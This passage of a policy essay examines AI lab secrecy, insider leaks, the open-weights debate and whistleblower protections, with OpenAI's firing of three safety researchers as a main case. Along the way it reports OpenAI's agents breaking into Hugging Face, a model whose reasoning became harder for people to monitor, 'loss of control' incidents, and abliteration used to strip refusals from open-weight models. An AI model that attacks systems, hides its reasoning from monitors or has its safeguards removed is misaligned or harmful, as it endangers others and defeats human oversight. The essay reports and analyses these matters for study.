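He released no documents. He came closest to revealing something confidential when he claimed that executives and senior researchers express more fear in private than they do to the press, but he did not name them. He told Mills (2026), in *Scoop*, that he had not seen Anthropic compromise safety to stay ahead of its competitors, but that he expected the pressure to race would lead companies to cut corners. The headline calls him a whistleblower, which fits only in the sense that he warned of a danger, since he did not accuse Anthropic of breaking a rule.

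Like Coxon, Theodore Hall feared what might happen later, but Hall wanted a second country to have the bomb, while Coxon wanted every company to slow down. In that respect Coxon is more like Joseph Rotblat, who resigned from Los Alamos, though Coxon used his departure to start a public argument.

His sincerity is easier to assess than that of most leakers. He had been at Anthropic for four months and left two months before any of his equity there would have vested. He still owned equity in OpenAI, and a slowdown could reduce its value. He could hardly have predicted the size of his audience, which Wilder might point to because he regards attention as the main reward for many leakers.

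### How three safety researchers came under suspicion

By October 1, 2026, OpenAI had dismissed Jasmine Wang, a program manager on its safety team, and researchers Mikita Balesni and Tomek Korbak. The fullest account is in the Hindustan Times article *The signal chats that cost OpenAI researchers their jobs*, which reproduces a Wall Street Journal investigation.

The case grew out of a technical dispute. Many AI models write out their reasoning step by step before they answer, which researchers call a chain of thought. People can read it and may notice when a model is planning to misbehave. In 2025, before they joined OpenAI, Balesni and Korbak led a paper, with Wang among the co-authors, that urged companies to keep this reasoning readable. By the summer of 2026, people at AI companies were discussing new designs that would let models reason for longer while writing down less of their reasoning.

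Ryan Greenblatt, then chief scientist at Redwood Research, an outside safety organisation, drafted a proposal for companies to avoid such designs. Balesni shared a link to it in an internal OpenAI channel that included Pachocki. In August, Balesni and several colleagues wrote a similar proposal. Balesni says he discussed it with a board member and a senior executive, received permission to speak to Greenblatt about it, and removed company secrets before sending it to him.

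Korbak had separate reasons to talk to Greenblatt. OpenAI had let METR, a nonprofit that evaluates the risk of people losing control of AI, investigate the Hugging Face attack, and Korbak was METR's main technical contact there. METR hired Greenblatt to help analyse the records. Korbak communicated with him through OpenAI's internal messaging system and on Signal, an encrypted messaging app. People at OpenAI already disagreed about how much METR should see. Korbak worried that its investigators would get too little access, while Mia Glaese, a vice president, wanted to keep outside groups from seeing OpenAI's intellectual property.

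On September 1 The Information, a technology news site, reported that OpenAI's newest model, Astra, used a technique that made it more powerful but made its thinking less visible. Within weeks OpenAI began looking for the source. Security staff asked Wang, Balesni and Korbak, among others, to unlock their personal phones, and found that some of them had set their Signal messages to disappear. Balesni says the investigators named Greenblatt as the suspected leaker. A week later, OpenAI called Wang, Balesni and Korbak into simultaneous meetings and dismissed them.

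### OpenAI's account and the researchers' account

OpenAI has explained its decision only in general terms. It first said that the three had mishandled sensitive information outside company procedures. On October 9, it said its investigation had found "a significant breach of trust beyond what's outlined in the letter they published" (The Indian Express, 2026). It denied dismissing anyone for raising safety concerns. According to KJZZ's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety*, OpenAI also told NPR that all three had violated policies more than once, and that the problem went beyond their work with an outside evaluator.

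The researchers say they did authorised work and that the reasons OpenAI gave them were pretexts. Each describes a different exit conversation:

- Korbak says OpenAI told him that the problem was how he had communicated with METR, without saying what he had done or when. "Talking to METR was my job," he wrote.
- Balesni says OpenAI told him he had talked too much to outside safety organisations, which he took as an accusation of leaking intellectual property. He denies it.
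- Wang says the stated reason was that she had accessed an executive's email. She had once needed the access for recruiting and had asked the company to remove it nearly a year earlier, but it had not done so. In September she opened a sensitive message by mistake and, by her account, reported it immediately.

On October 8, the fired OpenAI safety researchers published a four-page letter to the company's safety leadership. They denied being The Information's source (Forlini, 2026, *Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members*) and wrote that they had coordinated their outside contacts with board members and top executives (Engadget, *Fired OpenAI safety researchers dispute their dismissals in open letter*). They asked OpenAI to keep its models' reasoning readable, to keep its promise to admit outside safety auditors, and to set clear rules for how staff may work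 with them. They did not ask it to publish its models or their designs.

OpenAI said it agreed with these recommendations. It later told the Journal that Signal was not an approved channel, though using it was not the only reason for the dismissals. It also said it had no problem with Wang's access to the inbox in itself.

### What nobody has established

The public still does not know who told The Information about Astra. Greenblatt denies giving it confidential information. OpenAI has not publicly accused any of the three of being the source, or said what information they mishandled or who received it. Its phrase "breach of trust" could mean anything from a careless message to a serious leak.

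In *Being a pain in the ass to (or in) AI companies*, Wiblin thinks the explanations were probably pretexts, since OpenAI dismissed all three at the same hour but gave each a different reason. The pattern is suspicious, but one investigation can uncover different violations by different people. OpenAI had tolerated open criticism from these employees before. In a post that Mowshowitz quotes, Korbak had written that he was unhappy with much of what OpenAI did, and very happy that he was allowed to say so. But OpenAI might accept general criticism more easily than a campaign to restrict the design of its next models.

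The disappearing messages make the dispute harder to resolve because the researchers may no longer be able to show that the messages were innocent, and OpenAI may be unable to prove that they weren't. Korbak says disappearing messages are a basic security practice throughout Silicon Valley.

After the Journal's report in October, Balesni said part of him hoped for a less sinister explanation, "just a badly executed investigation" made worse by paranoia and lack of sleep, according to The Hans India's *OpenAI fires three safety researchers over Signal chats*. That would explain why people with approved reasons to talk to a suspect fell under suspicion themselves, but OpenAI claims there was a further breach, which suggests it thinks it found more than that.

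By early December 2026 OpenAI had released no more detail, and there was no public sign that a court or an independent investigator had examined the evidence. One of the researchers' fears was that OpenAI would use their dismissal to end its work with METR, but in November it signed agreements with METR and three other outside assessors. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, argues that the terms fall short of what OpenAI's chief executive had promised.

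Their other fear, that colleagues would stop speaking up, is harder to check. Korbak says former colleagues have told him they are afraid to talk to outside organisations or raise safety concerns. Like the FBI raids on people who had complained officially about the NSA, this fear could make an approved route seem hardly safer than a leak.

### Many protesters and few known leaks

None of these cases involved the monopoly objection. The Right to Warn signatories wanted to be able to discuss risks, and Coxon and the *Pacing the Frontier* signatories were concerned about speed. Balesni, Korbak and Wang wanted selected outsiders to examine OpenAI's systems. The staff who complained about internal security wanted fewer people to have access to the technology. The demand for open weights reached the public that July mainly through a letter signed by companies.

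These cases include about half a dozen actual or alleged disclosures of confidential material: the two alleged leaks of 2024, the messages shown to the New York Times, the accounts of weak security given to NDTV, the details of Astra, and a draft federal AI bill that Anthropic had circulated privately. Wiblin says the bill would make it very hard for the government to halt dangerous AI training. He does not say who leaked it, and the source may not have been an employee, since people outside Anthropic had seen it.

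*Pacing the Frontier* alone had 1,386 signatories by Wang's count. If there were really 60 leakers and all of them had signed, about 4 percent of the signatories would have leaked. But that is not the leak rate among people who reject their employer's secrecy, because the letter was about pace, and many who signed it may think the secrecy is justified.

The known cases are also a minimum. A leak usually becomes public only if a journalist publishes it or an employer finds it, and most reporters protect their sources. A document passed to a competitor, or to a friend at another lab, might never become known. An insider who objected to a monopoly would be especially likely to leak privately in this way, so the absence of such leaks from the record is weaker evidence that none happened than the absence of public protests is for protests.

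Not every suspected insider is a dissenter. In October 2026 the US Justice Department announced the arrest of Abdulrahman Alfozan, then an OpenAI engineer, and accused him of hiding a recording device in an executive meeting room. According to the court filings, he had also searched for internal documents about executives' trips to Saudi Arabia, his home country. No court has tested the charges, and nothing made public so far suggests that he objected to secrecy.

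None of the known disclosures is reported to have included model weights. The report on Astra came closest to revealing protected technology, and it shows that evidence of a risk can also be useful to competitors. People worried about AI safety had reason to want to know that a leading model was becoming harder to monitor, but rival companies could also learn from the report that a technique of this kind could make a model more powerful. Pachocki called the report "confused", but he was also worried about starting an industry-wide race to build models that nobody can monitor. The leak could have helped to start that race, though whoever was responsible may have wanted to prevent it.

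## Would an AI lab employee who favours openness leak model weights?

An AI lab employee who favours openness probably would not leak model weights. He has a motive if he thinks the lab is wrong to keep its models to itself, but he can also work for openness lawfully, and a leak would risk prison for a gain that might last only months. No confirmed case of an insider leaking a frontier model's weights on principle is publicly known. The risk still deserves attention because nobody can recall the weights once a single copy is out.

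### The case for openness

Microsoft's copy of the July 24 open letter, *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026), lists more than 200 signatories. They worry most about advanced models being concentrated in a few companies. Everyone else would then depend on those companies' prices and rules, and a failure at one company would affect all its customers. With open weights, a university or a small business can run a model on its own machines and adapt it. Shivam notes that it can also keep using the model if the developer withdraws it or changes the terms.

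The second argument is about scrutiny. The signatories point out that closed models can fail or be breached in ways outsiders cannot detect. Researchers who have the weights can study a model without asking its developer's permission. Open weights would have settled only part of OpenAI's dispute over METR's access, because METR also wanted records of what OpenAI's agents had done, which the weights do not contain.

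Some academic researchers make similar arguments. In *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models*, Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues (2024) say one benefit of open models is that more people get to decide what a model may and may not do. They also think critics should measure how much risk an open model adds beyond what people can already do with existing tools, such as a search engine.

The third argument is that defenders need models as capable as the ones attackers use. When OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face in July 2026, closed AI services blocked part of the forensic work because they could not distinguish the investigators from the attackers. Hugging Face reportedly used GLM 5.2, an open-weight model, to analyse more than 17,000 of the intruders' actions. This is good evidence that open models are useful in an emergency, but weaker evidence for releasing the most capable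 ones, because a model that anyone could already download was good enough and closed developers could also loosen restrictions for trusted defenders.

The signatories ask the government not to restrict open weights. They do not claim that every developer must publish its models, so OpenAI and Google could sign while keeping their best models closed. Many signatories also have a commercial interest. Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia and 24 other companies sign open-weights letter* points out that none of the first companies to sign sold access to a closed frontier model. To have a motive for leaking, an employee would have to go further than the letter and believe his own employer is wrong to withhold a particular model.

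### What critics say about released weights

The signatories concede that developers cannot control weights once they are released. Perrigo (2026) adds in *The OpenAI Hack Is Fueling a New Fight Over Open-Source AI* that it is almost impossible to find and destroy every copy of a model that turns out to be dangerous.

Anyone who has a model's weights can also remove its safeguards. Developers train models to refuse certain requests, such as help with weapons, and altering the weights to stop these refusals is called abliteration. CBS News' *Open-weight AI models are more vulnerable to manipulation and can lack oversight* found more than 8,000 models on Hugging Face by searching for "abliterated". Users can trick closed models into misbehaving too, but the developer may notice and close their accounts. Anthropic recently closed the accounts of users whose requests could have supported biological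 weapons development.

Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, doubts that openness will favour defenders. In a post published by Anthropic, he worries that a capable model could help someone quickly turn a virus into a weapon, while developing a defence would take years. He does not want to ban open weights, but thinks developers should have to test all sufficiently capable models, open or closed, before release. He also rejects the argument that open weights prevent power from concentrating. Fortune (2026) reports his view that they merely shift power to whoever has the most computing capacity.

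That last reply is only partly convincing. A company with huge data centres can do more with a released model than a university can, but the university can still do more than it could without the release. Amodei's point about testing is stronger, and it counts especially against a leak. A developer can test a model before deciding whether to publish it, and delay if the results are bad. An employee who leaks the files makes that decision for everyone, perhaps without having seen the results.

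A leak would also serve the aims of openness less well than an official release. Businesses and universities would hesitate to build on stolen files because the owner could sue them, while criminals and hostile governments would use them anyway. And a leak would end any head start the developer had planned to give defenders. Anthropic, for example, intended to offer its Mythos model first to a small group of customers who would evaluate its uses in cybersecurity.

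### How far Hall's reasoning applies

Like Theodore Hall, an employee who objects to a lab withholding its technology could not achieve his aim through publicity alone. He would have to hand over the technology or persuade the lab to release it.

The comparison fails in several other ways, most of which make a leak harder to defend. The monopoly Hall feared was real, and it lasted four years even with his help to the Soviets. In AI, several companies compete at the frontier, and Perrigo reports that people in the industry generally put open models three to six months behind closed ones. An employee might reasonably fear that a few companies will dominate AI, but he cannot claim that one company has a monopoly.

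Hall also chose a single recipient, and he expected two nuclear powers to restrain each other. An employee who posts weights online gives them to everyone, including people whom threats of retaliation would not deter. Sending them to one company or government instead would only add another holder of a closed model, and it would be much closer to ordinary industrial espionage.

The Soviet Union needed factories, plutonium and years of work to turn Hall's information into a bomb. Model weights are a finished product that someone with enough suitable chips could start using almost at once. But weights lose value much faster than a bomb design, because developers keep releasing better models.

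An AI researcher who favours openness can resign and join a company that publishes models, an option Hall lacked because no laboratory published bomb designs.

### Models and documents that have already escaped

At least two companies have lost control of model weights, and neither loss is known to have been a protest. In February 2023 Meta offered LLaMA, a family of language models, to researchers who applied for access. About a week later, someone posted a link to the files on the online forum 4chan. The leaker could have been one of many approved researchers or a Meta employee, and nobody has publicly identified them. They may have believed in openness or wanted attention. Meta published the next version, Llama 2, for anyone to download that July, so a believer in openness would have waited only about five months.

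In January 2024 an anonymous user uploaded a model called Miqu to Hugging Face. Arthur Mensch, the chief executive of Mistral, confirmed on X that it was a compressed copy of one of the company's older models. He blamed an "over-enthusiastic employee" of a customer with early access. That description doesn't show that the employee objected to secrecy, and Mensch was describing someone else's motive. Mistral also published many of its models, so it was an unlikely target for someone protesting against closed AI.

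Anthropic accidentally exposed nearly 3,000 internal documents in March 2026 because its content management system made uploaded files public by default, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic leak reveals new model "Claude Mythos"* (2026). The documents included draft announcements of Mythos, a then unreleased model, but there are no reports that they included weights.

| Loss | What got out | Who had access | Documented principle |
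|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA, 2023 | Weights | Meta staff and approved researchers | None; person unknown |
| Miqu, 2024 | Compressed weights of an older model | Mistral staff and early-access customers | None; Mensch blamed enthusiasm |
| Anthropic, 2026 | Draft announcements and other documents | Anyone, because of a wrong setting | None; accidental |

In the LLaMA and Miqu cases, the developer had already given the files to people outside the company. Frontier labs are usually more careful with their best models. According to VentureBeat, OpenAI said in October 2023 that it shared the weights of its proprietary models only with Microsoft, then its technology partner. The two leaks are therefore a poor guide to how often a lab's own staff would leak a closely held model.

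No principled leak of model weights has been confirmed. This is good evidence that there has been no public one, because users would soon recognise a frontier model that someone posted online, but a private transfer could stay hidden.

### The charges against Abdulrahman Alfozan

The best-known insider case of 2026 involves a different suspected motive. Prosecutors accuse Abdulrahman Alfozan, a former OpenAI engineer, of hiding a recorder behind a television in a room where executives met. The Los Angeles Times' *Here's what we know about the man* (2026) reports that the device was thumb-sized and built around a microcontroller listed on Amazon for $24. He is charged with illegally intercepting oral communications, and his lawyer stressed that he is not charged with acting as a foreign agent. OpenAI said it had no indication that he had improperly accessed or copied model weights.

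In an October court filing, prosecutors alleged that a member of the Saudi royal family had repeatedly urged Alfozan to join an AI venture in Saudi Arabia. He agreed but said he would not leave until his stock vested, according to CBS News' *Ex-OpenAI engineer accused of planting bug in office*. Prosecutors suggested that he might have wanted to advance his own business prospects, help a foreign government, or both (The Standard's *US judge orders Saudi engineer held in OpenAI case*).

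By November the prosecutors were more cautious, telling the court that they knew of no evidence that Alfozan had engaged in espionage, stolen trade secrets or acted for a foreign government, according to Hindustan Times' *'No spy story'*. The next week they said investigators had recovered 540 recordings from one of his devices, dozens of them allegedly of OpenAI meetings, and had found trade-secret material on his computer. An engineer might have such material for his work, so its presence does not show that he stole it.

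On November 24 Judge Alex Tse ordered Alfozan's release on a $1 million bond. The next day prosecutors asked the court to send him back to jail, arguing that his Saudi connections gave him a reason to flee, and a hearing was due on December 3, according to KQED's *Federal Prosecutors Want to Revoke Release of Alleged OpenAI Spy*. Alfozan has pleaded not guilty, and his trial is scheduled for January 20.

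Even if prosecutors prove everything they have alleged, the case would be weak evidence about believers in openness. Someone who secretly records executives to help his own career or one government benefits most if nobody else hears the recordings. Alfozan was also waiting for his stock to vest, whereas Jacob Coxon left Anthropic before any of his had vested.

Prosecutors also described a motive of personal gain in the one case that has ended in a conviction. In January 2026, a jury convicted Linwei Ding, a Google engineer who had uploaded hundreds of confidential files to a personal account. The Justice Department said he was "secretly working to enrich himself" and two Chinese companies.

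### Why most believers in openness would not try

Employees who favour openness can act on that belief without breaking any rules. They can argue for it publicly, as many of their employers do, or join a company that publishes weights, such as Mistral or Nvidia. Some would not have to leave, because OpenAI, Meta and Google DeepMind offer open-weight models alongside their closed ones. A researcher who moves also takes his skills with him, and over several years those may do more for openness than one stolen model would.

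The short lag between closed and open models further reduces what a leak could achieve. If open models catch up within six months, a leaker risks his career and his freedom to give the public something it would soon have anyway. But "three to six months" is a rough estimate of the gap to models that labs have released, and the gap to models they use only internally could be longer. The gap could also grow if governments banned open weights or if one lab pulled far ahead, either of which would strengthen the monopoly objection.

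The legal risk is serious. Ding originally faced four counts of trade-secret theft, each punishable by up to ten years in prison, according to ABC News' *Ex-Google software engineer charged with stealing AI technology*. A principled leaker would have a more sympathetic motive, but he would still have taken one of his employer's most valuable assets. Lab employees also have a lot to lose financially. OpenAI paid Alfozan $385,000 a year and gave him $2.2 million in equity when he joined.

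Weights are also harder to take than most secrets. Nathan Laatsch, the defence intelligence employee, could copy documents by hand, but nobody can write out billions of numbers. Part of a model is also usually of little use, whereas Ellsberg could leak a useful part of a study. A model with a trillion parameters takes up about a terabyte if each number is stored in one byte. That size makes an unusual transfer easier to notice, though it does not prevent theft. In May 2025 Anthropic said it had started limiting how fast data could leave the systems that hold its weights, partly to take advantage of the weights' size.

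Few employees have direct access to model weights. In a 2024 report, RAND, the think tank where Ellsberg once worked, called weights an AI developer's "crown jewels". Its recommendations include storing copies on a few monitored systems and giving fewer people access to them. Irregular's *Securing AI Model Weights* explains that the researchers identified 38 distinct ways of attacking weights and defined five levels of security. They considered attackers ranging from opportunistic criminals to the best-resourced governments, so a dissenting employee is only one of the threats a lab has to plan for.

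Outsiders cannot easily tell how well the labs have followed this advice. OpenAI says it keeps weights out of its main code store. That separation was useful in July 2026, when researchers at the security firm Hacktron AI used an Anthropic model to break into employees' accounts and reached the code store. According to NDTV, a senior OpenAI executive moved a quarter of the company's production engineers to security work in August. The reassignment suggests that OpenAI takes the problem seriously but thought its defences needed a lot of improvement.

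### A rough estimate of the risk

An invented example shows how these obstacles combine. Suppose 200 people at a lab can reach the weights of its best model, and 10 percent of them think the lab is wrong to withhold it. Suppose also that each of those 20 people has a 0.5 percent chance of trying to leak the model in a given year, and that half of all attempts succeed. The expected number of successful leaks per year is:

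200 × 0.10 × 0.005 × 0.50 = 0.05

This works out to about a 5 percent chance of a leak each year, or about 22 percent over five years if nothing changes. This estimate covers only leaks by people who object to withholding model weights, and excludes hackers, spies and thieves.

| Assumptions | People with access | Opposed to withholding | Opponents who try each year | Attempts that succeed | Chance of a leak each year |
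|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | 200 | 10% | 0.5% | 50% | 5% |
| Half the access | 100 | 10% | 0.5% | 50% | 2.5% |
| Half the opposition | 200 | 5% | 0.5% | 50% | 2.5% |
| A tenth as many try | 200 | 10% | 0.05% | 50% | 0.5% |
| Ten times as many try | 200 | 10% | 5% | 50% | 40% |

Halving the number of employees with access to the weights halves the risk of a leak, as does halving the share of them who object to secrecy. Doing both cuts the risk to a quarter. This assumes that the employees who lose access are as likely to object as those who keep it. If a lab removed access only from those least likely to object, the risk would hardly change.

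The labs presumably know how many people can access their weights, although outsiders do not. They can also learn something about how likely a theft is to succeed by paying specialists to attempt one. The share of staff who oppose withholding weights is harder to find out. No public survey has measured it, and *Pacing the Frontier*, the largest employee letter of 2026, was about the speed of development.

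The share of opponents who would try to leak in a given year is the least known input, and the estimate depends heavily on it. The starting assumptions imply 250 successful leaks per year per million people with access, close to the highest of the three rates Grimes estimated from famous exposures (245). At his lowest rate, about 4 per million, the yearly risk for 200 people would be less than 0.1 percent. His rates are unreliable and describe people revealing information, not copying large protected files, so they cannot show which end of the range is closer to the truth.

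The lack of known cases does not narrow the range much either. If five labs had each faced a 5 percent annual risk for three years, there would still be a 46 percent chance that none had suffered a leak.

The inputs can also rise together. If one lab pulled far ahead and open models stopped catching up, more of its employees might object to withholding the weights, and those who objected might feel more justified in acting. If both shares doubled, the yearly risk in this example would rise from 5 percent to about 18 percent, even if the lab's security stayed the same.

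## What can an AI lab do to make its secrecy acceptable to its staff?

An AI lab can do most for employees who fear that secrecy hides a danger. It can protect those who report the danger and let outsiders check whether they are right. Disclosing risks and incidents can partly satisfy employees who think the public should know more. Employees who object to the lab's exclusive control of its models are harder to satisfy, because they want other people to have the technology. The lab can explain why it withholds a model and let staff challenge the decision, but it will still need to limit who can copy the weights.

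### Matching remedies to objections

An employee who believes that managers are ignoring a dangerous test result wants someone competent to look at it. He can take it to a regulator if the law protects him, and an outside evaluator with access to the lab's records can check whether he is right. Neither the regulator nor the evaluator has to make the result public.

That would not satisfy an employee who thinks voters are entitled to know about the risk. California's SB 53, a 2025 law on frontier AI, requires certain developers to publish a safety framework and a report on each new frontier model, according to Mayer Brown's *California Enacts SB-53* (2025). But they send their assessments of catastrophic risk and their reports of critical safety incidents to the state's Office of Emergency Services. An employee who wants the public to hear about a particular incident may find that the law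 requires the lab to tell only officials.

A lab that regularly published its own incidents would give staff less reason to leak them. In November 2026 California sued OpenAI. The state's attorney general said the Hugging Face attack was one of 80 incidents that showed a "loss of control", according to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*. No court has tested that claim.

Neither reporting nor publication answers the monopoly objection. Even if an evaluator found that a lab was honest and its model safe, the lab would still be the only one to have the model. A favourable finding might even strengthen the objection, because it would remove one of the lab's reasons for withholding the model.

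### California's SB 53

SB 53 took effect on January 1, 2026, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Worker protection regulation in Act on frontier artificial intelligence models*. Its whistleblower rules protect frontier developers' employees whose jobs include assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents. Other staff must rely on California's general whistleblower law, which protects reports of legal violations.

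A covered employee may report a specific and substantial danger to public health or safety from a catastrophic risk, or a violation of the act's safety rules. They may report it to the state attorney general, a federal authority, a supervisor, or a colleague with the authority to investigate or fix the problem.

In *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try*, Sayidali, Ganz and Koch (2026) criticise the threshold for a catastrophic risk, which is more than 50 deaths or injuries or $1 billion in damage. An employee may have good evidence of a danger without being able to show that it is that large. But they leave out the second ground for reporting, which lets a safety researcher who sees a large developer break its own published framework report the breach without predicting a catastrophe.

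Large developers must also let these employees report anonymously inside the company. Greenberg Traurig's *California Expands Whistleblower Retaliation Protections for Employees in the AI Sector* (2025) explains that the developer must update the employee monthly on its investigation and send quarterly summaries to its officers and directors. The updates could matter as much as the anonymity, since many employees who keep quiet about misconduct expect nobody to act.

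### The EU rules

The European Union's whistleblower directive protects more people than SB 53 does. A European appendix to OpenAI's *Raising Concerns Policy* (2026) lists former employees, job applicants, contractors, suppliers and shareholders among those protected. They may report potential breaches of EU law to the company or to national or EU authorities.

In November 2025 the European Commission's AI Office opened an online tool for anonymously reporting suspected breaches of the AI Act, the EU's main law on artificial intelligence. The EU Whistleblower Directive's protection against retaliation was due to cover such reports from August 2, 2026.

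Unlike SB 53, the directive sometimes protects a person who goes to the press. He is protected if he reported the problem first and no one took appropriate action in time. He is also protected if he reasonably believes that there is an imminent or manifest danger to the public interest, that reporting to an authority would expose him to retaliation, or that someone might conceal or destroy the evidence. These conditions resemble the ones Delmas sets for a justified leak.

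### The AI Whistleblower Protection Act

No US federal law is written specifically for AI whistleblowers. Senator Chuck Grassley introduced the AI Whistleblower Protection Act in May 2025 with support from both parties. According to The Legal 500's *Congress Weighs Federal AI Whistleblower Protections For Tech Industry Insiders* (2026), it would protect current and former employees and independent contractors who report violations of federal law involving AI, a company's failure to respond properly to a specific danger, or security weaknesses that might let foreign entities obtain AI technology.

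Employees could take these reports to Congress, the Justice Department or their employer, according to Legisletter's *S. 1792*. An employee who suffered retaliation could get their job back and double their lost pay. They would first complain to the Labor Department, and could sue in federal court if the department did not act.

The bill would also stop companies from making employees sign away these rights. Sayidali and colleagues recall that in 2024 Daniel Kokotajlo, an OpenAI researcher, risked losing nearly $2 million in equity by refusing to sign a lifelong promise not to disparage the company.

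In June 2026 Grassley and Chris Coons, a Democrat, offered nearly identical protections as an amendment to the annual defence bill. In late September Grassley tried to pass the separate bill by unanimous consent, a quick procedure that a single senator can block. The bill was still pending in November and will lapse if Congress does not pass it before the new Congress meets in January.

The next Congress may try again. Scott Wiener, who wrote SB 53 as a state senator and has won a House seat, proposes federal protections for AI whistleblowers, according to Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026). Another House bill, the FRONTIER Act, would replace state laws on frontier safety, including California's, according to Saxena's *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (2026). One of its two authors has since been rewriting it to override only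 weaker state laws, according to Lau, Frame and colleagues' *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (2026).

### Would these laws protect someone who released model weights?

Almost certainly not.

| Law or bill | Who it covers | What they may report | To whom | Release of weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SB 53 (in force) | Frontier developers' staff who work on critical safety risks | Catastrophic danger, or a violation of the act | State attorney general, federal authorities, supervisors, colleagues who can act | Does not protect it |
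| EU directive (in force) | Current and former workers, applicants, contractors and others | Breaches of EU law | The company or public authorities; the public in limited cases | Protects it only if needed to reveal a breach, which is very unlikely |
| AI Whistleblower Protection Act (pending) | Current and former employees and contractors | Security weaknesses, violations of federal law, neglected dangers | Congress, the Justice Department, the employer | Would not protect it |

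SB 53 and the federal bill protect reports to particular recipients, which don't include the public or a rival company. An employee could perhaps argue that he gave the attorney general a copy of the weights as evidence of a danger, but test results or internal messages would usually show the danger with much less risk.

The EU directive protects a disclosure only if the person making it had reasonable grounds to believe it was necessary to reveal a breach. Keeping a model private does not in itself breach the AI Act. Abusing a dominant market position can break EU competition law, but an employee could report the abuse without handing over the model.

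Legislators have generally treated the theft of weights as a danger to prevent. SB 53 requires developers to describe how they protect their weights, according to Fisher Phillips' *California Lawmakers Pass Landmark AI Transparency Law for Frontier Models*. The federal bill could protect an employee who warned that weak security would let a foreign government steal a model, but not someone who passed the model to that government.

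### The labs' own reporting policies

OpenAI's policy, dated January 12, 2026, covers contractors and interns as well as employees. They can raise a concern with a manager or the compliance team, or anonymously through a reporting line that OpenAI set up in April 2024. They may also report to an outside authority without telling the company. OpenAI lists media leaks and the use of unauthorised communication channels as misconduct. The use of unauthorised channels later came up when OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers.

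OpenAI handles reports of misconduct differently from concerns about AI safety. It investigates alleged misconduct and aims to acknowledge a report within two business days. For a safety concern, compliance staff and relevant experts check whether the right people are making the decision with enough information. They can refer the matter to senior leaders or to the board's safety committee, but OpenAI does not consider this review a formal investigation.

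In the policy, OpenAI also asks employees who dislike a decision to consider whether their colleagues acted with good intent, reasoned soundly and had a meaningful debate. If so, OpenAI says, "disagreement alone does not mean something has gone wrong." This is reasonable advice about a close call on safety, but an employee who thinks the company should not have exclusive control of a model could accept that the debate was thorough and still object to the result.

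Anthropic has published a policy for reporting failures to follow its Responsible Scaling Policy, which sets out its rules for managing the risks of more capable models. AIWI, a group that supports AI whistleblowers, called OpenAI's reporting policy the most comprehensive from a frontier lab. It found that xAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had not published theirs, but its comparison is undated, so they may have done so since.

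### Outside evaluators at Anthropic

In September 2026 Anthropic pledged to let outside evaluators work inside the company with access similar to its employees', and OpenAI promised to do the same. Anthropic said on October 15 that it had begun giving this access to METR. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) explained that the company could not publish everything relevant to safety because some of it would help malicious actors or was commercially sensitive. It wanted evaluators to see this information and publish their conclusions.

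Anthropic gave six staff from METR, an outside evaluator, company computers, office space and roughly the same access as its own risk assessment teams, according to NDTV's *Anthropic Grants Outside Evaluator METR Employee-Level Access In AI Safety Push*. They cannot see customer data, legally privileged information or the design of the models. Anthropic cannot veto their findings. It can remove narrowly defined kinds of information, but METR can publicly question those removals. Anthropic has also encouraged its staff to talk to METR as they would to colleagues working on the same risks, according to UA.News' *Anthropic grants six METR researchers employee-level access*.

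METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), a separate review that began before this arrangement, examined how much AI was speeding up the company's research. METR could publish its main conclusions about risk, but Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, though METR had the right to tell readers so.

The same access let METR disagree with Anthropic in public. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the catastrophic risks from Anthropic's mid-July models were low, but thought the models might already have crossed the company's early warning threshold for automated research. An employee with the same doubt would know that outsiders had seen the private evidence and raised that doubt, which is a reason not to leak.

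### Outside evaluators at OpenAI

OpenAI announced its first four assessors on November 16 in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*. METR will look for misbehaviour in the company's largest reinforcement learning run, a type of training in which a model learns from rewards. Apollo Research will place six people at OpenAI for four months to study whether models try to subvert human control. Transluce will review OpenAI's own tests in a six-week pilot, and Goodfire will examine how the models work internally, mainly for OpenAI's researchers.

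The critics' main complaint is that OpenAI controls too much of the process. Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) points out that OpenAI will choose which employees Apollo can speak to. (The magazine's parent company is suing OpenAI.) HeadTopics' *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), a repost of an NPR story, reports that if an employee OpenAI has not approved contacts the assessors, the assessors must involve the company before having a substantive conversation. OpenAI replied that assessors can ask to speak to other employees and that it expects to deepen the arrangement over time.

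Apollo also cannot publish what employees tell it unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo establishes it independently, though Mowshowitz notes that Apollo can say when OpenAI refuses to confirm something. This rule keeps rumours out of the reports, but together with the rule on contacts, it makes the assessors a poor confidential channel for a worried employee. He would have to identify himself to the company he wanted to complain about, or use the anonymous reporting line.

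One critic also objected that no assessor can read OpenAI's internal Slack messages. Reading them would show assessors what staff say to one another, but staff might write less freely if they knew outsiders were reading. Private interviews, which METR had proposed in October, avoid that problem.

### What could answer the monopoly objection

An employee who objects to exclusive control needs to know why the lab is withholding a particular model and what would lead it to release the model. The lab's reason can easily fail to persuade him, as Anthropic's explanation for removing evidence from METR's report shows. Sam McCandlish, a co-founder, wrote that publishing what was speeding up the company's research would be commercially damaging and could give others "a roadmap" to go faster, according to ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). An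 employee worried about a dangerous race might agree, but one worried about monopoly would notice that the same secrecy preserves Anthropic's lead.

A lab could make its reasons more credible by stating them in a form staff can test. For example, it could say that it will withhold a model's weights until outside experts find that releasing them would add little to the risk of biological attacks, and that it will review the decision in three months. Open models may catch up within months, so an annual review would often come too late. Setting a review date and then ignoring it would probably lose the lab more trust than never setting one.

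A lab can use staged access to reduce its exclusive control over a model before it releases the weights. It might first let universities and public-interest researchers study the model on the lab's computers, and later publish the weights of an older version. It should be careful about sending out copies early, because LLaMA and Miqu both leaked after their developers shared copies with selected outsiders.

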